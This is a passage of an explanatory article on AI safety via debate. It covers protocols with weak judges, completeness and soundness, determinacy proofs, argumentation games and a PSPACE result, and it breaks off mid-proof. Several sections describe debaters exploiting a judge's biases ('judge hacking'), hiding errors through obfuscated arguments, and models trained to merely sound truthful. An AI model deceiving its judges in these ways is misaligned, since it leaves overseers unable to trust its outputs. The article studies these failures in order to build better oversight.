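# Debate protocols with imperfect judges: when is the true side guaranteed to win?

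## What a debate protocol is and what it is supposed to guarantee

A debate protocol is a set of rules under which two opponents argue for opposite answers to a question and a judge weaker than either of them picks the winner. The rules set who speaks when, which moves are legal and how the judge reaches a verdict. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed such protocols as a way to train artificial intelligence (AI) systems on tasks whose results people cannot check unaided. The opponents are AI systems, often two copies of one model, and the judge is a person or a smaller model standing in for a person.

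Mathematical proofs show that under certain rules the true side can always win, provided the judge decides in the way each proof assumes. Real judges do not always decide that way.

AI researchers also use the word "debate" for methods in which several models discuss a problem in turn and then take a majority vote. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) distinguishes these methods from debate before a judge. The voting methods have no weaker outsider who decides, and the proofs about debate protocols do not cover them.

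### A debate over one claim in a research paper

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the parts of a debate protocol with an example. An AI agent, Alice, has finished a project in quantitative social science. Her paper relies on a statistical assumption, which she claims is justified. The judge is a person who cannot retrace the whole project. All parties accept that the claim holds if most of the published papers in the area are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 such papers. Alice splits her claim into 99 sub-claims, one for each paper, and marks 66 of them true. If she had marked fewer than 50 true, she would have contradicted her own claim and lost immediately.

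Bob, a second AI system, now picks one paper that Alice marked true and disputes it, without having to go through all 99. Alice may then have to split that sub-claim into smaller ones, and Bob picks again. After an agreed number of rounds, the remaining question is small enough for the judge, who answers only that question. Alice wins if the answer agrees with her mark, and otherwise Bob wins.

A decomposition breaks a claim into sub-claims whose answers settle it, then breaks those down the same way until each piece is simple enough to judge. The questions at the bottom are called leaves. Two rounds of splitting into 99 give 9,801 leaves, and the judge looks at only one. Bob can pick the wrong sub-claim and let a lie through, and much of the theory concerns how he should pick and how many times the debate must run to expose a lie.

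### Why a weak supervisor wants an argument

People can demonstrate some tasks, and a model can learn these by imitation. There are other tasks that people cannot perform but can recognise when done well, such as Irving and colleagues' example of a robot doing a backflip. Developers train models on these tasks with human feedback. People rate the outputs, and training makes highly rated outputs more likely. This method stops working when people can neither do the task nor tell a good result from a bad one. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that raters who cannot distinguish true outputs from false ones will train a model merely to sound truthful.

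Such tasks can be ordinary. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the example of drafting a contract, where a misplaced comma can cost millions of dollars and no developer can afford to have experts read every line of every draft to produce a single training label. In Li and colleagues' example, the research agent might compute hundreds of statistics on different subgroups and build its paper around the most surprising one. A reader of the finished paper could easily miss that it had done this. The general problem of giving accurate feedback to a system that can do more than its supervisor is called scalable oversight.

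Debate uses the judge's verdict as the training feedback, so nobody has to supply the correct answer. In the original proposal the game is zero-sum, so whatever raises one debater's chance of winning lowers the other's by the same amount. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) uses a version that is easy to write down. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model supplies the ratings. One model plays both Alice and Bob, and a smaller model, which the training leaves unchanged, judges each debate eight times. Alice's reward r is the share of votes in her favour and Bob's is 1 − r, so a six-to-two verdict for Alice gives her 0.75 and Bob 0.25. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the kinds of message that earned more reward.

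The scheme is meant to reward Alice most for making claims that Bob cannot refute. It assumes that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others. After training, Irving and colleagues would take the model's opening answer and skip the debate, while Brown-Cohen and colleagues would still run the debate, without a human, and trust Alice's output as long as Bob reports no flaw.

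### Moves, strategies and the two halves of a guarantee

In *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), two debaters, Alice and Bob, alternate for k rounds, with k fixed before play. Alice speaks first and writes messages a₁, …, aₖ, and Bob writes b₁, …, bₖ. Together, the messages form the transcript. A verdict rule V reads the question x and some or all of the transcript, and outputs 1 if Alice wins and 0 if Bob does.

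A legal move is a message that the rules allow. In a theoretical protocol, debaters can still send illegal messages, but the verdict rule makes them lose if they do. In the research-paper debate, for example, Alice would lose if her marks did not add up to her claim. Experimenters can instead build limits into the software. Michael and colleagues gave each debater 750 characters a turn, up to 250 of which could be quoted word for word from a source text. Quotations were highlighted so that the judge knew they were genuine.

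A strategy is a complete plan. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, define it as a rule that assigns to every point where a debater must speak, given the question and the messages so far, a choice of what to write, possibly a random one. It therefore covers replies to attacks that may never come. A winning strategy is a plan that wins whatever the opponent does. For Alice to have one means

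∃a₁ ∀b₁ ∃a₂ ∀b₂ … ∃aₖ ∀bₖ : V(x, a, b) = 1.

Alice can choose her opening message, and then each later message in response to Bob's replies, so that she wins the verdict whatever Bob says.

Nothing so far mentions truth. Two further properties bring it in.

- Completeness: if Alice's claim is true, an honest Alice wins against any Bob.
- Soundness: if Alice's claim is false, an honest Bob wins, or wins often enough, against any Alice.

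When the outcome depends partly on chance, Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2023 definition uses two probabilities, c above one half and s below it. An honest Alice with a true claim must win with probability at least c (completeness), and an Alice with a false claim must win with probability at most s against an honest Bob (soundness). Any constant gap between c and s is enough, because the parties can repeat the debate and take the majority outcome. Neither property is useful alone, since a protocol would be complete if the judge always sided with Alice and sound if the judge always sided with Bob. A truth-tracking guarantee is a proof that a protocol has both properties under stated assumptions.

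Completeness and soundness guarantee a single honest strategy, fixed in advance, that wins against every opponent. Some protocols guarantee only that for each dishonest Alice there is some Bob who beats her, and which Bob that is depends on how she plays. Li and colleagues consider this weaker guarantee a real drawback in practice, because training settles much more reliably on a strategy that is best against every opponent.

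### The judge as an oracle

Nobody has a program that reproduces human judgement, so the proofs model the judge as an oracle, a black box that takes a question u and returns an answer O(u), which is either 0 or 1. The protocol can use the oracle's answers but cannot inspect how it produces them. The oracle takes only simple questions, so it might be asked whether one clause of a contract contradicts another, but not whether the whole contract is sound.

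In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2023 model, the debaters can also query the oracle. Their queries represent what a trained model has already learned about how people would answer, and take no human time. Only the judge's queries represent a person reading something, so the number of those queries measures how much human effort the protocol requires. The paper also explains why two debaters are better than one. Complexity theory has theorems on how a weak checker can verify the work of a single powerful prover, but they fail when that work may depend on an oracle's answers, and having two provers compete makes efficient checking possible again.

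### Four questions that people run together

Whether debate "works" can mean at least four things:

1. Does the game end with a winner?
2. Is the winner the true side?
3. Can the honest debater find the winning moves with limited computing power?
4. Does the judge decide as the rules assume?

Formal protocols fix the length of the debate and assign a verdict to every possible transcript. Debates in ordinary language need a stopping rule, and stopping as soon as the judge feels sure can end them too early. In Irving and colleagues' example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped on feeling sure would have stopped too early twice. Irving and colleagues instead end the debate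 when one side resigns because it has nothing left to say that it expects to change the judge's mind.

However, a protocol can guarantee a winner without guaranteeing that the true side wins. Suppose the last speaker wins, and Bob speaks last. The game always ends with a winner, and Bob has a winning strategy whether or not the disputed claim is true. (The property that one of the two players must have a winning strategy is called determinacy.)

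The true side is sure to win only if the small question the judge answers is connected in the right way to Alice's large claim. In the research-paper debate, correct marks on all 99 sub-claims must give the correct answer to the original claim, and Bob must have a false sub-claim to pursue whenever a claim is false. Irving and colleagues proved in 2018 that suitable rules provide this connection for a very wide class of problems, if the judge makes no mistakes and the debaters have unlimited computing power.

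Real debaters have no such power, so they may be unable to find a winning move even when one exists. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes the typical problem, called an obfuscated argument. Alice breaks a false claim into many sub-claims, exactly one of which has a wrong answer, and she chooses them so that neither she nor Bob can work out which one. Theoretical soundness then does little to help Bob, who knows there is an error but can't point to it.

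Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) make similar distinctions in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. Before relying on debate, a developer would have to show that honesty is the best strategy, that it remains the best for debaters with realistic computing limits, that training actually produces that strategy, and that the human judgements used in the process reward correct answers reliably enough. Proving one of these does not establish the others. Buhl and colleagues expect the human judgements to be among the hardest parts to get right.

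### How a judge can fall short

Debate is designed for a judge who knows less than the debaters, so a judge's limited ability is not in itself a fault. It becomes one when the judge cannot answer even the leaf, the final question the debate reaches, or cannot follow the exchange that led to it. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never seen. The debaters narrow it down to whether one statement about "left adjoints" follows from three others. A judge who does not know the term might still be able to check the inference by its form, though they say that whether people do this well is an empirical question. They also imagine a debate of 100 statements with a judge who can take in only three at a time.

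Random errors are mistakes that vary when a judge is asked the same question again. The UK AI Security Institute's post *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* therefore models the judge as a map from questions to probability distributions over answers. Random errors are fairly harmless because they average out. If a judge has an independent 80 per cent chance of being right each time, the majority of nine answers will be correct about 98 per cent of the time. Buhl and colleagues likewise expect random errors to average out during training.

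If a judge's error is systematic, asking the same question nine times produces the same wrong answer nine times. One source of systematic error is belief bias, the habit of rating an argument by whether its conclusion fits what one already believes. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that human evaluators' biases can lead to such errors. Replacing one judge with a panel helps only to the extent that its members don't share the bias. Within the oracle model, the remedy is for the protocol to find different questions that the judge answers correctly.

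Judges can also be swayed by presentation. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, single out four tendencies: anchoring on whatever information came first, mistaking length for quality, mistaking technical language for expertise, and accepting logical fallacies as sound reasoning. Unlike the simple oracle, whose answer depends only on the question, a judge with these tendencies gives different answers to the same question on the same evidence when the wording changes. Having an opponent does not automatically fix this because, as Liu and colleagues note, exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it as a flaw. Irving and colleagues anticipated a case in which Bob makes one emotionally convincing point and one weaker point, and Alice shows that the weaker one is misleading. Under the rules, the judge should count that against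 Bob, but instead continues to believe his emotionally convincing point.

Holland and colleagues observe that an honest debater usually has many true arguments to choose from and can decide which to give, in what order and how to frame them. Even when the verdict is correct, these choices can affect what the judge believes about other matters. Completeness and soundness don't rule this out, because they apply only to the verdict.

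Training makes the recurring faults worse than they would be in a one-off argument, because it rewards whatever wins. If a certain phrasing or kind of leaf reliably fools the judge, the debaters will tend to drift towards it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) calls this judge hacking, which means winning by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right. The speaker in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* acknowledges this common worry and answers that the other debater has to expose the manipulation, under rules that let the judge disregard anyone arguing in bad faith. That answer relies on the same judge recognizing the manipulation once Bob has pointed it out.

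### Consultancy, the usual comparison

Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a baseline for experiments on debate. In consultancy, a single adviser, the consultant, argues for one answer without an opponent. The judge sees both candidate answers and can question the consultant, whose assigned answer is correct half of the time. They doubled the consultant's length limits so that the judge had as much argument to read per round as in a debate, leaving the presence of an opponent as the difference between the two protocols.

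They meant consultancy as a worst-case version of training with human feedback. In both, one person deals with one expert who may be unreliable. In ordinary training the expert misleads only sometimes, as an unintended result of training, whereas the consultant must argue for the wrong answer in half of all sessions. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that this makes consultancy a rather easy baseline to beat. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* makes the related criticism that a consultant can be artificially weak when forced to defend an answer it would not endorse.

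Kenton and colleagues' 2024 study adds two comparisons. In open consultancy, the consultant chooses which answer to defend, which is closer to how people use AI systems. In direct question answering, the judge gets no help. This second comparison matters because a protocol can beat ordinary consultancy, where half of the consultants argue for a false answer, and still leave the judge no better off than with no adviser.

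## How argument games are proved to end and to have a winner

To prove that the true side wins a debate, one must first show that some side can always win. Long before anyone proposed debates between AI systems, game theorists proved that one player must have a winning strategy in any game where play always ends, both players see every move, and each finished play has a definite winner. This property is called determinacy, and its proof doesn't depend on how accurate the judge is.

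### Working backwards from the verdicts

Suppose Alice has to defend a claim in a very short debate. She opens by citing either a survey or an experiment. Bob objects to some feature of what she cited, and Alice closes by defending it or by narrowing her claim. That makes eight possible debates. Write A after each one that the judge would award to Alice, and B after each one that the judge would award to Bob:

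```
Alice cites
|
+-- the survey; Bob objects to
|     +-- its sample:     Alice defends it -> A    narrows her claim -> B
|     +-- its wording:    Alice defends it -> B    narrows her claim -> B
|
+-- the experiment; Bob objects to
      +-- its sample:     Alice defends it -> B    narrows her claim -> A
      +-- its controls:   Alice defends it -> A    narrows her claim -> A
```

Each letter marks an endpoint of the game tree. (Game theorists call endpoints leaves, but they are whole finished debates, unlike the leaf questions of a decomposition.)

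We can find out who can win by working backward from the last move. Suppose Alice cites the survey. If Bob objects to its sample, she can defend it and win, but if he objects to its wording, both of her closing messages lose. Bob chooses the objection, so he will pick the wording, and citing the survey is a losing opening. If Alice cites the experiment instead, she can win by narrowing the claim whichever objection Bob raises, so she has a winning strategy.

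This procedure is called backward induction. Apt and Simon (2022), in *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information*, use it to give a short general proof that every finite win-or-lose game is either white or black, meaning that either White or Black has a winning strategy. A game with only one position is already over, and its label shows who won. In any larger game, each first move leads to a smaller game, which by induction already has a colour. If White moves first and some move leads to a white game, White chooses it and wins. If every move leads to a black game, Black wins whatever White does. The proof does not require the players to alternate, so it also covers debates in which one side speaks twice in a row.

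Textbooks usually call this Zermelo's theorem, after Ernst Zermelo's 1913 paper on chess. Schwalbe and Walker (1997), in *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory*, translated the paper and found that most modern statements of the theorem misdescribe it. Zermelo did not use backward induction, which seems to appear first in John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1944 book. He also allowed infinite games and counted them as draws. He was most interested in how many moves a player in a winning position needs to finish the game.

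If a game can end in a draw, we can conclude only that either one player can force a win or both can force at least a draw. Apt and Simon prove this by applying the theorem twice, once with every draw rescored as a win for Black and once with every draw rescored as a win for White. A debate whose judge may answer "undecided" can, like chess, end in a draw. To guarantee a winner, the rules have to count that answer for one side, for instance against Alice because she made the claim.

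### The same result by negation

There is an even shorter proof, which Amir and Evstigneev (2016), in *On Zermelo's theorem*, give for any two-player game with a fixed number of alternating moves. It starts from the formula for Alice's winning strategy under a verdict rule V, ∃a₁ ∀b₁ … ∃aₖ ∀bₖ : V(x, a, b) = 1. Suppose that this is false. Then no opening message works, so for every a₁ there is some b₁ after which the rest of the formula is false, and the same reasoning applies to the rest. The negation passes through the formula one step at a time, turning each "there exists" into "for all" and each "for all" into "there exists", until it reaches the verdict:

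∀a₁ ∃b₁ ∀a₂ ∃b₂ … ∀aₖ ∃bₖ : V(x, a, b) = 0.

This means that whatever Alice writes, Bob has a reply that keeps him on course to win. In other words, he has a winning strategy. Since a statement or its negation must be true, one of the two debaters has a winning strategy.

The proof works however many messages a debater can choose from at each turn, but it doesn't show which debater has the winning strategy. Backward induction would show that, but only by visiting every position. Even under Michael and colleagues' limit of 750 characters a turn, an alphabet of 30 symbols allows more than 10^1,107 different messages. In a real debate, then, one debater has a winning strategy, but nobody can use this result to find out which one.

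### Making a debate stop

Both proofs require the game to end. A fixed number of rounds guarantees this, but Irving and colleagues' resignation rule does not, because two stubborn debaters may never resign.

Another method is to find a quantity that falls every round and cannot fall forever. In the research-paper debate, Bob's picks reduce the number of leaf questions beneath the disputed claim from 9,801 to 99 and then to one.

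A quantity that keeps falling can guarantee that a game ends without setting a limit on its length in advance. *Well-Founded Extensive Games with Perfect Information* (Apt and Simon, 2021) describes a bargaining game in which one player picks a whole number k of at least 2 and claims the fraction 1 − 1/k of some good. While k is above 2, the other player can ask for a better offer, which lowers k by one, or reject the offer and end the game. At k = 2, the other player can only accept or reject. Every play ends, but there is no upper limit on how long a play can last, because the first player can start with any k. Apt and Simon prove that in win-or-lose games of this sort, one player still has a winning strategy.

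A debate with a length limit on messages is simpler because each debater has only finitely many possible messages. By König's lemma, if every play ends and every position offers finitely many moves, the whole game tree is finite. So any rule that ensures such a debate ends also ensures that it has a maximum length, even if nobody has worked out what that length is.

The remaining method is to ban repetition. Amir and Evstigneev treat chess as finite because it has finitely many positions and the game ends in a draw when a position occurs for the third time with the same player to move. Zermelo had argued that a ban would not deprive anyone of a win, because if a position comes up twice on the way to a win, the winner could have played the first time as they did the second. Dénes König pointed out that the loser might not respond the same way both times. According to Schwalbe and Walker, László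 Kalmár then completed the argument by proving that a player who can force a win can force one in which no position recurs.

A ban on repetition is much harder to apply in ordinary language. Debaters can keep rewording an argument, so somebody has to recognise when two different messages make the same point. If each message is limited to 750 characters, a ban on exact repetition would in theory still end the debate, but only after an impractically large number of messages.

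### Dialogue games for logic

Paul Lorenzen and Kuno Lorenz used argument games to define what it means for a formula to be logically valid. In their tradition Alice is the "proponent", who states the formula, and Bob is the "opponent", who challenges it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dialogical Logic* (2022) gives the rules for each logical word:

- When a player states "p and q", the challenger chooses which half the player must state.
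- When a player states "p or q", the player chooses which half to state.
- To challenge "if p then q", the challenger states p, and the player must answer with q.
- To challenge "not p", the challenger states p, and there is no defence.

Alice may state a basic sentence (one with no logical words) only if Bob has already stated it. A player who has no legal move loses, so these games need no judge.

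Suppose Alice claims "if p and q, then p". Bob challenges by stating "p and q". Alice can't yet state p herself, so she asks Bob for the left half of his statement, and he has to state p. Now she can state p too, and Bob has no move left.

Winning one play does not show that a formula is valid, because the loser may have played badly. For example, "p, and if p then p" is not valid, since p might be false, but Alice still wins if Bob asks her for the second half. He should have asked for p, which she cannot state. A formula is therefore valid only when Alice has a winning strategy for it.

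Without limits on repetition, these games can run forever. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dialogical Logic* gives an example under rules that stop Bob, but not Alice, from challenging the same statement twice. Alice claims that if not everything lacks a certain property, then something has it. Bob states the premise. Alice challenges it by stating that everything lacks the property. Bob names an object, Alice states that this object lacks the property, and Bob challenges that by stating that it has the property. Alice may answer only Bob's latest challenge, which has no defence. She can only challenge the premise again, so the same four moves repeat without end.

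The version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy prevents this with "repetition ranks". After Alice states her formula, Bob and then Alice each choose a whole number, which is the limit on how many times that player may challenge the same statement. Every play is then finite, and Alice has a winning strategy exactly when Bob has none. As in the bargaining game, no single limit on length covers all plays, because the players can choose numbers as large as they like. Under the rules for classical logic, Alice has a winning strategy for exactly the valid formulas. No algorithm can decide validity for every formula containing "all" and "some", so there is no general method for finding which player has a winning strategy.

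Limits on repetition can also change who wins. For example, when Alice defends "p or not p", Bob asks which half she will state. She cannot yet state "p", so she states "not p", and Bob challenges by stating "p". In the game for intuitionistic logic, which does not accept "p or not p" as a general law, a player may answer each challenge only once, and only while it is the latest unanswered challenge. Alice therefore has no move and loses. In the game for classical logic, she may answer the same challenge as many times as her number allows. If she chose 2, she goes back to Bob's original question, answers "p", which he has just stated, and wins. The two games differ only in when a player may go back and answer again. Designers of debate protocols make the same choice when they decide whether Alice may revise an earlier answer.

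### Games on a graph of attacks

Other games leave out the content of arguments. An argumentation framework, which Phan Minh Dung introduced in 1995, consists only of a set of arguments and a list of which ones attack which. Jha, Belardinelli and Toni (2019), in *Formal Verification of Debates in Argumentation Theory*, review several ways of choosing which arguments to accept. The most cautious way yields a set called the grounded extension. For a finite framework, this set can be built in rounds. The first round accepts every argument that nothing attacks. Each later round adds every argument whose attackers are all attacked by arguments accepted in earlier rounds. The process ends when a round adds nothing.

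In the matching game, Alice puts forward an argument, Bob answers with an argument that attacks it, Alice attacks Bob's argument, and so on. A player with no move loses. Alice may not repeat an argument, but Bob may. On a finite framework, Alice has a winning strategy for an argument exactly when it is in the grounded extension.

Each accepted argument has a rank, the number of the round that added it. If Alice plays an argument of rank 5 and Bob attacks it, some accepted argument of rank 4 or lower attacks Bob's argument, and Alice answers with that one. Her ranks keep falling until she plays an argument that nothing attacks, and Bob has no reply. *Dialogue-based Explanations for Logical Reasoning using Structured Argumentation* (2025) uses this kind of falling rank to analyze grounded dispute trees.

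If Alice starts with an argument outside the grounded extension, at least one of its attackers is not attacked by any argument in the extension. Otherwise, the construction would have added Alice's argument. Bob plays that attacker. Any reply Alice makes is then also outside the extension, so Bob can respond the same way each time. Alice never reaches an argument that nothing attacks, and because she may not repeat herself, she eventually runs out. The ban on repetition doesn't hurt her when she defends a grounded argument, because each argument she plays has a lower rank than her last. *Credulous and Skeptical Argument Games for Complete Semantics* (2014) proves a related lemma: an argument cannot enter the grounded extension if its only defender is itself.

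In a chain where c attacks b and b attacks a, nothing attacks c, so the construction accepts c first. It then accepts a, because c attacks a's only attacker, b. In the game, Alice plays a, Bob plays b, Alice plays c, and Bob has no reply, so Alice wins. If Alice had started with b, Bob would have played c and won.

Suppose that a and b attack each other and there are no other arguments. The grounded extension is empty, because every argument has an attacker. Without a rule against repetition, play alternates between a and b forever. If Alice may not repeat an argument, she loses whether she starts with a or b, so Bob's victory over a does not establish b. If Bob may not repeat instead, Alice wins whichever she starts with, so she can successfully defend either of two arguments that contradict each other.

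Other papers allow the loop and assign it a result. *The Skeptic's Argumentation Game* (Bowers, Xia and Ludäscher) calls a position a draw if neither player has a winning strategy, and treats the argument as undecided. *Tenability and Weak Semantics* (Andrews, San Mauro and Spoerl, 2026) counts endless play as a win for Alice, since she has held out against every attack. In the "strong" version of its game, each side can add to its earlier commitments but never withdraw them, and Bob must bring an attack that Alice's position does not already counter. With the mutually attacking pair he has none, so Alice wins with whichever argument she chose. These conventions leave the attacks unchanged but differ in how much Alice must do to have her argument accepted. A debate protocol must settle that too if its debates can stall.

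The judge of an AI debate normally sees a single play, which is a problem if a single win proves little. Caminada, in *A Discussion Game for Grounded Semantics*, designed a game in which one win for Alice is enough. *ABDA-NL* (2026) describes its four moves. Alice can declare that an argument "has to be the case", and Bob can reply that an attacker "can be the case". Bob can concede an argument only after retracting all its attackers, and he can retract an attacker only after conceding an argument that attacks it. In the chain, Alice declares a, Bob raises b, and Alice declares c. Nothing attacks c, so Bob concedes it, retracts b and then concedes a. Bob cannot concede early, so by the time he concedes Alice's main argument, the play has dealt with every attack on it.

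This game is also short, with a length proportional to the number of arguments the proof needs, whereas *Strong admissibility revisited* shows that the ordinary game can take exponentially many steps. Debates in natural language have no such safeguard. If Bob overlooks a good objection, we can't tell from Alice's win whether she could have answered it.

Once the attacks are known, finding the winner can be easy or very hard. In *Winning by Numbers*, Bowers, Caminada and Ludäscher give a method that computes the grounded extension in time proportional to the size of the graph. For the game in which commitments only grow, Andrews and colleagues prove that finding the winner is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with an amount of memory polynomial in the size of the input.

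### Endless, hidden and random play

In 1953 David Gale and Frank Stewart extended determinacy to some games that can go on forever. Suppose Bob can win only at a definite point in the game, for example when Alice contradicts herself, and Alice wins if that never happens. If Bob has no winning strategy, then on her turn Alice has a move that leaves him without one, since otherwise he would already have had one. Bob's own moves can't give him one either. Alice wins by choosing such a move every turn, because Bob then never wins.

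Gale and Stewart also showed that there are infinite games in which neither player has a winning strategy. Their proof uses the axiom of choice and does not produce a verdict rule that any judge could apply. A debate with a deadline is finite, so this exception does not apply to it.

Hidden moves are a more practical problem. In Matching Pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. As Apt and Simon point out, if the players move in turn, the second player has a winning strategy because they can see the first coin. If they move at the same time, neither player has one. A debate becomes Matching Pennies if Alice can use either of two arguments, Bob must prepare a rebuttal to one without knowing which she will use, and the judge sides with Bob exactly when he has prepared for the right one.

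For finite games of this kind, von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 guarantees only a value, which is an average result that Alice can secure whatever Bob does and that Bob can stop her from exceeding. To achieve this, the players may use mixed strategies, which means choosing moves at random with set probabilities. Here each player does best by tossing a coin, and Alice wins half the time, even if her claim is true and both of her arguments are sound.

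The judge can also introduce chance. Each endpoint of the tree then carries a probability that the judge picks Alice, and backward induction works as before, with Alice choosing the move that leads to the highest probability and Bob the lowest. Suppose the judge in the survey-and-experiment debate follows the marked letter 80 per cent of the time when Alice defends her evidence, but only 60 per cent of the time when she narrows her claim. Alice should still cite the experiment. Bob should object to its sample, because her best reply is then to narrow her claim, where the judge is less reliable. This reduces her certain win to a 60 per cent chance. When moves are open, neither debater needs to randomise, but backward induction now gives a probability of winning instead of a winning strategy.

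### A winner under any judge

None of these proofs depends on why an endpoint is labeled with a particular letter. In the negation argument, V can be any fixed rule that turns a transcript into a verdict, whether it rewards sound reasoning, the longer message, or the last speaker. As long as the debate ends, one of the debaters has a winning strategy.

In the small tree, one wrong verdict can change which player has a winning strategy. Suppose the judge sees narrowing a claim as a sign of weakness, and so gives Bob the debate in which Alice cites the experiment, Bob objects to its sample, and she narrows her claim. Bob can now win after either opening, so he has the winning strategy, although neither the truth of the claim nor the evidence has changed. A mistake elsewhere might not matter. If the judge instead wrongly gives Bob the debate in which Alice defends the survey's sample, she can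 still win by citing the experiment.

There are 256 ways to mark the eight endpoints, and each gives exactly one debater a winning strategy. Alice has it in 207 cases and Bob in 49. Her advantage comes from choosing both first and last, and does not depend on whether she is right.

The results about argumentation frameworks have the same limit. They link winning exactly to the grounded extension, but they take the list of attacks as given. If a judge fails to see that c refutes b, the theorem still holds, but it applies to a graph that lacks this attack. In that graph nothing answers b, so Alice loses with a.

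Debaters trained against a judge with a stable bias still play a well-defined game, and one of them has a winning strategy to learn. If training settles on a strategy that beats every opponent, that is evidence about the verdict rule, and training would have settled on such a strategy just as readily if the rule rewarded falsehood.

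## Why the true side wins when the judge is faultless

One debater has a winning strategy under any verdict rule. In 2018, Irving and colleagues proved that some rules always give that strategy to the debater on the true side, assuming a faultless judge and debaters with unlimited computing power. Their proof covers every problem in a class called PSPACE. The debates are of manageable length, and the judge only has to make a quick check at the end.

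### What PSPACE contains

Complexity theorists classify problems by how fast the work needed to solve them grows with the length n of the question. Growth is polynomial if it stays below a fixed power of n, such as n³, and exponential if it resembles 2ⁿ. When n is 100, n³ is a million and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰.

The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. NP contains those in which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. PSPACE contains those that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long that takes. This limit allows very long computations because a computer can reuse its memory. For example, a counter with 31 digits can count to 10^30.

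Irving and colleagues' examples of problems in PSPACE include running a physical simulation for exponentially many steps, counting exponentially many objects when each is easy to check, and playing perfectly in a version of Go with a limited number of turns. As far as anyone knows, no polynomial-time judge could solve the hardest problems in PSPACE without help.

Go shows how a debate can help. Suppose Alice claims that the player to move can win from some position, and Bob disagrees. They settle it by playing the game out. A novice who knows the rules can count the final score, even if they couldn't have judged any of the moves.

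In the table below, q is the question and H is the judge, a polynomial-time procedure that returns 1 or 0. Longer debates let the same judge decide harder problems. The last column gives the kind of training that Irving and colleagues compare with each debate length.

| Messages before the verdict | What the debate decides | Class | Comparable training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | H(q) | P | Supervised learning, in which a model imitates given answers |
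| One, from Alice | ∃a₁ : H(q, a₁) | NP | Reinforcement learning, in which a judge rates a model's answers |
| Two | ∃a₁ ∀b₁ : H(q, a₁, b₁) | Σ₂P, one level above NP | Two-round games |
| Polynomially many | ∃a₁ ∀b₁ ∃a₂ ∀b₂ … : H(q, a, b) | PSPACE | Games with a variable number of rounds |

### How a true claim stays true to the end

The last row relies on the standard theorem that every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time H for which the quantified statement in that row is true exactly when the answer to q is yes. In the debate, Alice chooses each value that follows a "there exists", Bob chooses each value that follows a "for all", and the judge computes H.

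The current position is the statement that remains after some of these choices. If the position is true and it is Alice's turn, it begins with "there exists", so at least one choice leaves it true, and an honest Alice makes such a choice. If the position is true and it is Bob's turn, it begins with "for all", so every choice leaves it true. By induction, a claim that is true at the start is still true after the last message. By then no quantifiers remain, and the judge can check the statement directly.

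Bob's half of the proof is symmetric. If the position is false on Alice's turn, it stays false whatever she plays. If it is false on Bob's turn, the "for all" statement has at least one counterexample, and he plays it. Together the two halves prove completeness and soundness, and they give each debater a single honest strategy that works against every opponent.

Here is a short example in which each letter stands for 1 (true) or 0 (false):

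∃a₁ ∀b₁ ∃a₂ : (a₁ or b₁) and (b₁ or a₂) and (not b₁ or not a₂)

The second and third brackets together require a₂ to differ from b₁. Alice correctly claims that the whole statement is true. If she opens with a₁ = 0, Bob can make the first bracket fail by playing b₁ = 0. If she opens with a₁ = 1, the first bracket holds whatever Bob plays, and the remaining statement, that for every b₁ there is an a₂ that differs from it, is true. She therefore opens with 1, Bob plays either value, and Alice plays the other. If Bob plays 0, the judge substitutes a₁ = 1, b₁ = 0 and a₂ = 1 and finds that all three brackets hold.

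Now add a fourth bracket, (not a₁ or a₂), which makes the claim false because Bob can win whichever value Alice opens with. If she opens with 0, Bob still plays 0 and breaks the first bracket. If she opens with 1, the new bracket forces her to finish with 1, so Bob plays 1 and the third bracket fails because a₂ equals b₁.

In both versions, the judge only fills in three values and checks the brackets. The debaters have the hard part: they must know at each turn which choices keep the position true or false. In a statement with 200 letters, an honest Alice may need to know how an enormous number of possible continuations would turn out.

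### Turning a long computation into a short debate

The standard theorem is about alternating machines, a theoretical kind of computer that Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer (1981) defined in *Alternation*. Such a machine can branch into several computations at once. At an existential state it accepts if at least one branch accepts, and at a universal state it accepts only if every branch does. Chandra and colleagues proved that alternating machines running in polynomial time solve exactly the problems in PSPACE.

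*Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms* (Feigenbaum, 1998) describes the same model as two players with unlimited computing power who argue before a polynomial-time referee. The mathematics of the debate theorem is therefore much older than AI debate, and Irving and colleagues prove the theorem in two sentences. Their contribution was to treat the referee as a human supervisor and the players as models in training.

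The main idea of the 1981 proof is to cut a computation in half. If a computer's complete state fits into s bits, the computer has at most 2^s different states. If it ever returned to an earlier state, it would repeat itself forever, so if it ever answers yes, it does so within 2^s steps. Alice claims that the computer answers yes within that many steps, and names its final state.

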